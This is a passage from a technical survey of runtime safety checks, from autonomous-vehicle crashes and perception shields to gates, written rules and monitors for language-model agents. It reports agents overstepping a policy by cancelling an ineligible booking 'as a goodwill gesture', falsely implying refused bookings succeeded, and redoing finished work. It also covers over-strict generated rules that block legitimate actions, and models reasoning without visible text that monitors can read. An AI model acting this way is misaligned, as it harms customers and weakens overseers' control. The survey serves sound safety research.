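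Engineers can use tests to estimate how uncertain the perception software can become before the backup should take over. According to the agenda, this threshold rests on empirical evidence and isn't a guarantee, and a change in operating conditions can invalidate it. Engineers also lack an established way to combine proofs about one component with test statistics about another into a claim about the whole vehicle. Certification before deployment isn't enough, because the models and their surroundings keep changing. The agenda aims to let engineers recheck only the parts affected by an update, but the docking experiments suggest that they should also test how a new network works with its monitor.

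The most serious gap is that the monitor can depend on the opaque system for the facts it checks. In the braking example, the monitor needed only a distance and a speed. A monitor that reads a symbolic world model relies on the neural perception that built the model, so its safety check is also subject to the grounding problem: the learned symbols may not correspond to what they are supposed to represent.

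## The labels Uber's test car relied on before the 2018 crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software's rules for when to brake relied on labels that were wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the timing of those labels to within a tenth of a second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

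### From label to predicted path

The software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object "vehicle", "bicycle", "pedestrian" or "other", and used the label to infer the object's probable goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path, and changed the car's course or speed if that path crossed the car's.

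When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. It gave objects labeled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. It gave pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Away from crosswalks, it could still predict from a person's measured speed that they would cross, but only while it kept labeling them "pedestrian".

The woman was walking from left to right across the path of the car, which was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (20 metres per second).

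| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
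| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

After most label changes, the software had no earlier positions to work from and predicted that the pedestrian would stay where she was. When a label lasted, it predicted that she would move along the left lane with the traffic. It never predicted that she would cross the road. The software planned to steer around her on the right 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

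### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so in an emergency the software first suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard, and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator. If the danger remained, the car braked up to those limits when this would prevent the collision, and otherwise sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

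In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the wrong predictions mattered more than the one-second delay. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the collision point and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away. Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the same limits let the braking build up only slowly.

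The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had set to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, the same model of car also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or greatly reduced its speed before impact.

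### The Board's findings

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the failure to monitor the road and the driving system by the operator, who was visually distracted by a mobile phone streaming a television show. The operator looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from 6 seconds to 1 second before impact. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond in time.

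The Board also found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed video of operators at work. The Board listed two other contributing factors, the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

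The Board concluded that Uber had failed to manage a risk it should have anticipated, although it did not list the wrong labels as part of the probable cause. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported sometimes meeting people who were crossing away from crosswalks.

### Evidence after the crash

Because the labels and rules were readable, investigators could match each wrong prediction to the label and rule behind it. Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes and can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

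Uber then did its own test, running the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also included other changes, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference.

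The investigators' technical report names the sensor behind each label and says that the software gave priority to some tracking methods and to more recent observations. It doesn't describe the model that chose the labels, give its confidence in them, or explain why the same object was a "vehicle" at one moment and "other" at the next. It also notes that path prediction depended on many factors beyond those in its timeline. The crash clearly shows that the labels were wrong, but establishing that a reasoning shortcut was responsible would require knowing how Uber had trained the model.

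The role of the crosswalk is partly unclear. In one passage, the NTSB writes that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it writes that the system could identify pedestrians but would not give them the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The cause of the wrong labels is not well documented, although the missing goal is. Even without that goal, a stable "pedestrian" label might have been enough, since the software could then have used her measured speed.

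This readable information did not prevent the crash. The software reported no fault because, given its labels, it was following its rules. But the label's switching between "vehicle" and "other" several times within about a second was a warning that the software had not identified the object. A cautious rule could have slowed the car for that reason alone, but Uber's rules acted on whichever label was current.

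### A robotaxi that moved after a collision

Treating unidentified objects cautiously does not protect a car from errors in other variables. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. Cruise (2024) filed a technical analysis of the crash, by the engineering firm Exponent, with a California regulator. After a collision, the taxi's rules treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so Exponent concluded that the software's intermittent failure to classify the woman did not affect what the taxi did next.

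The software misjudged the woman's position. Just before impact, the lidar sensors that tracked nearby objects detected only her raised leg, and the software concluded that the taxi had been hit on its side. The rules required the taxi to pull over after a side impact of this kind instead of making an emergency stop. It had already stopped in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it moved off again after about 0.05 seconds and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

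The manoeuvre was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that such a stop need not carry the lowest risk. He argues that the taxi should not have moved without a remote operator's approval, because it had just lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had hit a few feet away. A check for abnormal wheel rotation finally stopped the taxi, without identifying the person underneath. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

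### Replacing one estimate with a set

Both cars acted on a single estimate of what was around them. A monitor with a proven braking rule can fail for the same reason. The vehicle in the previous section approaches a parked lorry at 20 m/s, needs 40 metres to stop and travels 2 metres between checks. If its distance sensor reads 45 metres when the gap is 38, the monitor predicts a gap of 43 metres at the next check and accepts "keep speed", although the vehicle can no longer stop in time. The Simplex proof is still valid, but it assumes that the monitor receives the true state, which is false here.

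Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace the single estimate with a set of possible states. They choose the set by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to calculate how large the set must be.

Engineers could compare 99 of the distance sensor's readings with the true distances and rank the errors by size. A new error under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking once it is added, so there is at least a 95 per cent chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the original 99. If that 95th error is 8 metres, a reading of 45 metres becomes a range from 37 to 53 metres, which includes the true gap of 38.

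The shield, a gate that limits which actions the system may choose, allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. The vehicle must now brake as soon as the reading falls below 50 metres. If the sensor always reads 7 metres too high, the real gap is still at least 41 metres when braking starts, so the vehicle stops in time. With the single estimate, it would have started braking only when the real gap was below 35 metres. However, a vehicle with an accurate sensor now brakes 8 metres earlier than it needs to.

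Scarbro and colleagues work with a finite list of states. For each state *s* and action *a*, they calculate *σ*(*s*, *a*), the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if the system takes that action and then makes the safest possible choices. An action is acceptable in a state if this probability is at most *λ*. If *C*(*o*) is the set of possible states for an observation *o*, such as a camera image, the shield allows

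{*a* : *σ*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *λ* for every *s* in *C*(*o*)}

### What the set guarantees

Conformal prediction guarantees only that the set contains the true state with a chosen probability:

P(*s* ∈ *C*(*o*)) ≥ 1 − *α*

At 95 per cent, this still allows an average of 1.5 misses in 30 images. Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for a whole run only when perception is perfect. If the system starts in a safe state and always has an allowed action, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − *λ*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *λ* = 0.1, the strictest value they tested, the bound is 10 per cent for one step but 96 per cent for 30 steps, so it guarantees little over a run of that length. They leave guarantees under imperfect perception, both for single actions and for whole runs, to future work.

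The researchers tested the shield on a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network used camera images to classify the robot's position and heading into 15 states. The researchers calculated how often the robot would leave the taxiway or turn too far, and how often it would get stuck because the shield allowed no action. For example, if the set of possible positions includes some near both edges, every steering command might be unsafe for at least one of them.

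The shield generally made failures less likely than an ordinary shield that trusted a single estimate. Raising the coverage from 95 to 99 or 99.5 per cent reduced failures further but made the robot get stuck more often. Some of that reduction is misleading, because a stuck robot can't leave the taxiway. At 95 per cent coverage, the robot could complete its run more often than with the ordinary shield, but at the higher levels it did so less often. The study doesn't cover what a stuck system should do next. Halting might be safe on an empty taxiway, but the Cruise crash shows that a fallback can also depend on a correct estimate of the situation.

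### When deployment differs from the calibration data

The coverage guarantee requires new data to resemble the calibration data, and a change in driving behaviour can break it. Suppose 90 per cent of the calibration readings come from long distances, where the set contains the true gap 99 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent come from short distances, where the set contains it only 59 per cent of the time. Average coverage is 95 per cent. If the vehicle later takes half its readings at short distances, coverage falls to 79 per cent, although the sensor works as before.

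A shield can itself cause such a change, because it alters which states the system visits. Scarbro and colleagues collected their calibration data without the shield. They suggest gathering new data with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating, but they have not tested whether this produces the guarantee they want.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid this problem by estimating error rates separately for each true state, so the rates don't depend on how often the system visits a state. Because the data are limited, the method gives each rate a range instead of a single value. It then combines these ranges with the system's earlier actions and observations to find every probability distribution over the states that fits the history. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable with at least a chosen probability under all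 these distributions.

For example, suppose the distance sensor reports either "enough room" or "too close". It reports "enough room" in 1 to 5 per cent of cases when the lorry is too close, and in 90 to 98 per cent of cases when there is room. If the history suggests a 20 per cent chance that the lorry is too close, a new "enough room" reading lowers this to at most 1.4 per cent. If the history suggests 60 per cent, the same reading lowers it to at most 7.7 per cent. A shield that requires 95 per cent confidence that there is enough room would allow "keep speed" in the first case and refuse it in the second. Uber's software, by contrast, dropped an object's history each time its label changed.

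The guarantee depends on the test data producing ranges that contain the true error rates, which happens with a chosen probability. If they do, every action the shield allows meets a stated minimum level of safety over a limited number of steps. The method also assumes that engineers know exactly how the system moves. In four case studies, including taxiing and balancing a pole on a cart, Scarbro and Mangal found that their shield and its variants improved safety over existing methods. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version could handle larger models by sampling possible distributions instead of covering them all, but it has no guarantee.

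The ranges allow for limited data, but not for every change in conditions. Suppose engineers tested the distance sensor in dry weather, and heavy rain raises its rate of wrong "enough room" reports from at most 5 per cent to 20 per cent. The true rate is then outside the range, so the guarantee no longer applies, and the shield may allow "keep speed" when it should block it.

Neither shield can protect against a danger that its model of the world leaves out. In Tempe, a set of labels containing both "bicycle" and "pedestrian" would have helped only if the model included pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Otherwise the shield could have classified continuing as safe under both labels.

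## A task record shown to an agent, spelled out for it or enforced

A language-model agent can act against an accurate record of its task, whereas Uber's software acted on an inaccurate record of the road. The agent carries out a long job, such as a company purchase, by using tools and answering a user's requests, so something has to record which steps are finished, waiting or cancelled.

In the simplest agents, the only record is the transcript, the text of the conversation so far, which the model rereads before each action. Magentic-One, a team of agents, adds a ledger that one agent rewrites in prose. In StateFlow, a state machine (a set of named states with rules for moving between them) determines the model's prompt and available tools. Workflow engines such as Temporal hold the state outside the model and enforce the order of the steps. An auditor could find the entry "step 3 done"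 in any of these systems, but it would affect the next action differently in each.

Developers usually test such systems as a whole, so the results don't show how much the record contributed. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, kept the model and tasks the same and varied only how strongly the task state influenced the agent.

### Steps, prerequisites and receipts

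In each test episode, a scripted user gives the agent a plan for buying equipment and then makes requests over 44 turns, out of order and with one change of plan. The task state is *G* = (*V*, *E*, *σ*, *α*):

- *V* is the set of steps.
- *E* contains the prerequisites. If (*u*, *v*) is in *E*, step *v* requires step *u*.
- *σ* gives each step a status: TODO, BLOCKED, DONE or CANCELLED.
- *α* is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly authorised the agent to repeat for the current request.

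Events determine a step's status. For example, signing the supplier's contract requires a budget code, so that step is BLOCKED until the code exists and then becomes TODO. A step becomes DONE only when there is a receipt for it, which combines a code for the step with an order number that is new for each request. If the agent writes that it has finished but there is no receipt, the step's status doesn't change.

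Zhang and colleagues compared four arrangements:

- With the transcript alone, the agent has only the plan and the conversation.
- The checklist adds the exact status of every step to each user message.
- A directive adds one line about the requested step, such as an instruction to execute it now or not to redo it.
- Enforcement adds the directive and a gate, which refuses work on steps that are blocked, cancelled, or done and not authorised for a repeat.

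The checklist comes from the program that generates the tests, so it is always right. For directives and enforcement, the agent's own model has to build the state machine from the plan, and another call to the model, the matcher, identifies the step each request refers to. Nobody corrects mistakes in the state machine or in the matcher's output.

An episode counts as a strict success only if the agent carries out every eligible request once, plus every authorised repeat, and nothing else. The table shows the share of successes in 128 episodes with ten-step plans, for two Qwen models with 235 billion and 35 billion parameters. In the lenient column, a receipt line doesn't count as new work if the model cites it while explicitly declining the request.

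| State reaches the agent as | 235B, no reasoning | Same, lenient | 235B, reasoning | 35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Exact checklist | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directives | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The strict measure makes small error rates look large. About 16 turns per episode concern a particular step, so if errors were independent, a score of 0.38 would mean that about 94 per cent of those turns were correct. The lenient scores also show that much of the checklist's apparent failure came from receipt lines inside refusals. But the four arrangements ranked in the same order when the agent called real software tools, where citing a receipt has no effect. In that test, the 235-billion-parameter model scored 0.34, 0.62, 0.96 and 0.98.

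Step-by-step reasoning before each reply narrows the gaps, and with ten-step plans the differences between neighbouring rows are no longer statistically significant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in all 32 of its episodes with reasoning and the transcript alone when the plan stated that each step is performed once. Without that sentence, it succeeded in 16. Some agent failures that look like poor memory are therefore caused by unclear instructions.

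### A finished step done again

In one episode, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user told it to sort out the delivery insurance, giving a new order number. The plan treats such a request as a reminder unless it explicitly orders a redo. When the checklist showed the step as DONE, the 235-billion-parameter model replied that it was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and booked the work again. When a directive told it not to redo the step, it confirmed the earlier work and booked nothing. It did the same under enforcement, so there was no repeat booking for the gate to block.

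To find out what the model was relying on, Zhang and colleagues went back to 248 such requests from the transcript-only runs. They changed one part of the prompt at a time and sampled eight new replies.

| Change to the prompt | Replies that repeat the step |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| Checklist added to the system prompt | 21% |
| Directive added to the user's message | 1% |
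| Agent's earlier receipt line rewritten as prose | 36% |
| Agent's earlier reply erased | 79% |

Of the interventions on the possible records that a step was done, changing the model's own earlier reply had by far the largest effect. When the model repeated a step, it usually checked the prerequisites, found them complete and carried on without mentioning that the step itself was finished. An auditor who read only the checklist would have seen an accurate record that had little influence on what the model did.

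Zhang and colleagues also had the model write its own status ledger, which nobody checked. The model scored 0.70 with this ledger and 0.55 with the exact checklist, but on the lenient measure the two were nearly equal (0.81 and 0.79). The ledger did not reliably control the model either. In 24 of the 26 cases where the model repeated a step, the ledger already listed that step as done.

With real tools, the checklist also reduced repeats from 39 to 2 over 50 episodes. Most of the remaining errors were steps that the agent took too early or that nobody had requested.

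### When the gate's state is wrong

Enforcement limits what the agent can do but doesn't show how well the model follows the task. A memoryless program that tries to carry out every request scores 0.99 behind the same gate, so the 0.98 mainly measures how accurate the gate's state is. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted that state, success fell from 0.98 to 0.72 at an average of about 0.8 errors per episode, and to 0.06 at about 6.5.

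A gate can also apply the right status to the wrong step. When another model reworded the users' requests, the matcher still identified 97.6 per cent of them correctly, but success with enforcement fell from 1.00 to 0.78. Most of the errors came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher assigned to a different equipment step. The directive then described work that was still due as blocked or already done, so the agent left it out. The same model understood the phrase when it had only the transcript. This is a grounding error in a system whose state machine is otherwise correct, and the refusal would appear properly justified in the log.

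The gate can block a wrong action but can't make the agent take the right one. A refusal can also leave the user with a reply that implies the booking went through, because the agent writes its reply before the gate checks the booking. With the 35-billion-parameter model, this happened in 70 of 86 refused bookings. Notifying the agent of the refusal within the same turn eliminated all such replies.

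Zhang and colleagues then tried the gate on two outside benchmarks. In the airline part of τ²-bench, an agent handles customers' bookings under a written policy. The agent's model converted this policy into rules for the gate. Enforcing the rules raised the 235-billion-parameter model's success rate from 0.39 to 0.54. Showing the model the relevant state raised it to 0.52, and a warning that the model could override raised it to 0.49, so the data do not establish that enforcement completes more tasks than the other two methods. Enforcement did prevent every action that broke the rules, whereas the model took 4 such actions when it saw the state, 8 with the warning and 26 with no added control. In one case, the model overrode the warning and cancelled an ineligible booking "as a goodwill gesture". The 35-billion-parameter model rarely attempted forbidden actions, and the gate made no clear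 difference to its success rate.

In PM-Bench, the agent has to notice when a planned task becomes due during a simulated week, such as returning a book when it passes the library. A list of finished and unfinished tasks can't settle whether a paragraph about a walk through town describes that moment, because that requires a judgement about free text. The 35-billion-parameter model scored 0.63 with the transcript and 0.72 with a checklist, where 1 is perfect. A gate that enforced the matcher's judgement of which tasks were due lowered the score to 0.55. It refused about 22 choices per run, and about 17 of these were tasks that were due. A gate that refused only finished or cancelled tasks lowered the score less, to 0.66.

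### Files whose locks change

Zhang's software could use receipts to update the state reliably. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied agents that have to work out the state themselves. Their agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end.

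The first message lists the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program switches one file's lock and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. If `alpha.log` starts locked, it is unlocked after one switch and locked again after two. The full history stays in the prompt, so the agent always has enough information to work out the state of every lock.

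Mouseli and Moayedi used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason in writing before a command or answer directly. The violation rate counts only attempts to move or delete a file still in the log folder, and is the share of these that target a locked file. Without reasoning, it was 22.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 15.2 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning, it was 1.4 to 2.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 3.4 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. The direct agents looked up a file's lock more often than the reasoning agents did, so their higher violation rate was not simply due to carelessness about checking.

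Keeping the earlier reasoning made little difference in these eight-turn episodes as long as the agent reasoned again at each step. It helped more in sixteen-turn episodes, where Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent. It also helped agents that had to choose their next command without reasoning.

A retained note can, however, make an agent less safe once it is outdated. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 situations in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then announced a switch that locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases, compared with only 10 when they removed the notes.

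New reasoning reduced the unsafe moves to 21. In all 21, the file's lock had also switched earlier, and the model's reasoning wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. The researchers suspected that the model was mixing up the announcements. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements cut the unsafe moves from 26 to 13.

### An accurate table beside the command

If reasoning helps only by working out the current locks, an accurate table of the locks should help just as much. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this on 400 saved situations per model by placing different texts before the next command. The results table shows how many attempts broke a lock. These are single decisions from later in the episodes, so the rates aren't comparable with whole-episode rates.

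| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as long as the reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The accurate table lowered the violation rate per attempt, but it also made the models attempt more moves. Qwen3-8B looked up locks 18 times instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79, so its total violations rose from 21 to 32. The table supplied the state but not the inference that a locked file should be left alone, which the model's own reasoning seems to provide.

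The models read the table correctly. When asked whether a file was locked, they distinguished locked from unlocked files almost perfectly. But with the same table in the prompt, they still issued commands that broke locks.

In an ordinary program, a line that prints a variable and a line that acts on it read the same stored value. A language model has no such shared variable. It computes the answer to "Is this file locked?" from the history and the question, then computes the next command from the history in a separate run, which may use different information. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can recover the state when asked, but not that it recovers or uses the state when choosing a command.

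Mouseli and Moayedi looked for this difference inside the models. They took two histories that differed only in one file's initial lock and ran the model on the unlocked version. They then replaced its internal activity at selected words with the activity from the locked version and measured how far the output *x* moved towards that version:

*R* = (*x*<sub>patched</sub> − *x*<sub>unlocked</sub>) / (*x*<sub>locked</sub> − *x*<sub>unlocked</sub>)

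An *R* of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and an *R* of 1 means it produced the locked version's output. In the middle layers, the answer about the lock depended mostly on activity at the words of the question. The command depended more on activity in the earlier history, where replacement gave an *R* of up to 0.57 for Qwen3-8B. A monitor that questioned this model about its state would therefore test a partly different computation from the one that chooses the action.

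The answers can also be systematically wrong. For files whose lock had not switched since the history last gave its value, Qwen3-8B's direct answers ranked a locked file above an unlocked one 99 per cent of the time. After an odd number of switches, they did so only 28 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance, because the model favoured the outdated value.

### Written reasoning as a readable variable

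Written reasoning passes the intervention test better than the table does. Mouseli and Moayedi again used pairs of histories that differed only in one file's initial lock. They let the model reason about each version, then swapped the reasoning between the two. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, although its history showed that the file was locked. When the file was unlocked, it moved it in 45. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly, moving the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the swap.

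The result was less general when the lock had switched once since the start. Qwen3-8B still followed the supplied reasoning and moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B did so in only 12 of 303, compared with 7 when it used its own reasoning. That model rarely moved the file after reasoning even when allowed to, so swapping the reasoning could have little effect.

Which part of the reasoning an auditor reads also matters. When the researchers switched only the explicit statements about a file's lock between "locked" and "unlocked", the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. In one edited text, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed `alpha.log` as unlocked but kept the original conclusion not to touch it, and the model left the file alone. The command apparently followed the plan at the end of the reasoning rather than the stated lock status. The researchers made the edit after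 the model had written its plan, so the lock status may still have shaped that plan.

The swap shows that supplied reasoning can control an action, but not that reasoning always includes everything that influenced the action. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommend in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning be monitored for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warn that this opportunity may be fragile. One reason is that models may come to need the text less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining and some architecture changes to better reasoning without written steps. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the example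 of GPT-6 Astra, which solved maths problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models could solve only those that would take at most 6 minutes.

A model with this ability can choose an action before it writes anything, much as the Prolog-trained model worked out answers before it wrote its programs. Its written reasoning might still be accurate, but an auditor couldn't assume that changing the text would change the action. The file-lock experiments don't show how often this happens in frontier models, because they covered only two small models on a task where written reasoning helped a lot.

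## Written rules that check an agent's tool calls

A check on the tool call itself works the same way whether or not the model's written reasoning is faithful. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to call a certain tool. The condition is one or more yes-or-no tests. If all of them are true, the enforcement step stops the agent, asks a person to approve the call, runs a different action or makes the model reconsider. In one example, the software asks the user to confirm before the agent transfers money to anyone who isn't a verified family member.

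AgentSpec runs inside the agent's loop, so it receives each proposed call before the tool runs. Checking its rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds to complete a task.

### One rule and three calls

Suppose a shop's agent handles complaints, and the shop has written one rule: "Before a refund runs, if the amount is over $100 and the order has no manager's approval on record, stop the call." The agent proposes three calls.

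| Proposed call | Trigger | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 for order 17 | Yes | Not over $100 | Runs |
| Refund $400 for order 18 | Yes | Over $100, no approval | Stopped |
| Give the customer of order 18 $400 in store credit | No | Not tested | Runs |

The third call costs the shop about as much as the second, but the rule doesn't cover store credit. The software therefore doesn't check the call and has no decision to log. The shop could refuse every call that no rule explicitly allows, but that would also block harmless calls that nobody had foreseen.

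For the second call, the log can record the rule, the amount and the missing approval. Anyone can reproduce the decision from these facts. But like the braking monitor's log, it doesn't show why the model proposed the refund. The entry would be the same whether the customer had asked for $400 or the model had misread $40.00. The log also can't show whether the recorded facts are right. If a manager approved the refund by phone but nobody entered the approval, the software would apply the rule correctly and refuse a legitimate refund.

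### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules by hand is slow, so developers also let language models draft them. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for embodied agents, which control robots, from guidelines about household dangers. Of the actions the rules stopped, 95.56 per cent were unsafe (the precision), and the rules stopped 70.96 per cent of all unsafe actions (the recall). For every 1,000 unsafe actions, they would therefore miss about 290 and also stop about 33 safe ones. Elsewhere the paper gives 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases stopped, which contradicts the recall.

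The faults were visible in the rules. One guideline warned against pouring liquids where they could do damage, but o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Another rule was meant to stop the robot from misplacing a lit candle but never checked whether the robot had picked one up. Rules that the researchers wrote themselves did better. With them, the robot carried out none of the dangerous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. This result is close to a best case, because the researchers worked from detailed descriptions of the risks.

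Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted the faults that arise when a model turns a company's written policy into rules. They used the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues had tried their gate. A model with 26 billion parameters processed each policy five times and proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. Ordinary software then compared the candidates with the list of available tools and their arguments, and found these defects:

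| Defect in the candidate rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every tool without a valid reason | 11 | 2 |
| Tests an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Requires something that no tool can supply | 5 | 0 |
| Demands the customer's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Blocks the tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

The last defect came from an instruction to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. The software repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. After repairs, rejections, merging duplicates and a vote across the five attempts, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate run with no checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail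 rules could not work. A leading commercial model also produced two of these kinds of defect, so a better model doesn't remove the need for the checks.

A rule can pass all these checks and still misrepresent the policy. A telephone company's policy told agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the policy allowed them. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations that had ended successfully. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

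A smaller error remained in the final airline rules. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a ban on every change to the flights in such a booking, although the policy lets these customers upgrade their cabin. The hand-written reference rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. Yu and colleagues found it only when they reviewed individual refusals.

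The model can also overlook part of a policy. It proposed no rules for 2 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 4 of the 12 in the retail policy. In the retail test, 21 of the 40 violations that got past the rules were violations of two clauses that had never become rules. One of these clauses limits which card or account can receive a refund. The log does not show such a gap, because a missing rule never triggers.

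### Conditions judged by a language model

Some conditions need judgement, such as whether a customer's reason for cancelling counts as illness under an insurance policy. Developers can pass such questions to another language model, and one of AgentSpec's enforcement steps prompts the agent's own model to re-examine its plan. The log then contains an answer such as "covered: yes" from a network as opaque as the one being supervised.

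*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested language models as judges of finished conversations from τ²-bench. In 11 conversations, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had changed a customer's data when it should have changed nothing. GPT-4.1-mini approved at least 10 of the 11, even with the policy in its prompt. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol approved 6 without the policy. With the policy it rejected all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the reviewers had judged entirely correct.

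A simple program did better by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. It caught all 11 and rejected only 2 of the 55 correct conversations. But the program took the expected answer from the benchmark, so a company would first have to specify which kinds of request should lead to a change. It also can't detect a change with the wrong content.

When Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review their measurements, the model incorrectly classified four bookings made 23 hours earlier as past the 24-hour cancellation deadline. A program that subtracts one time from another doesn't make this mistake, so ordinary code is better for checking such conditions.

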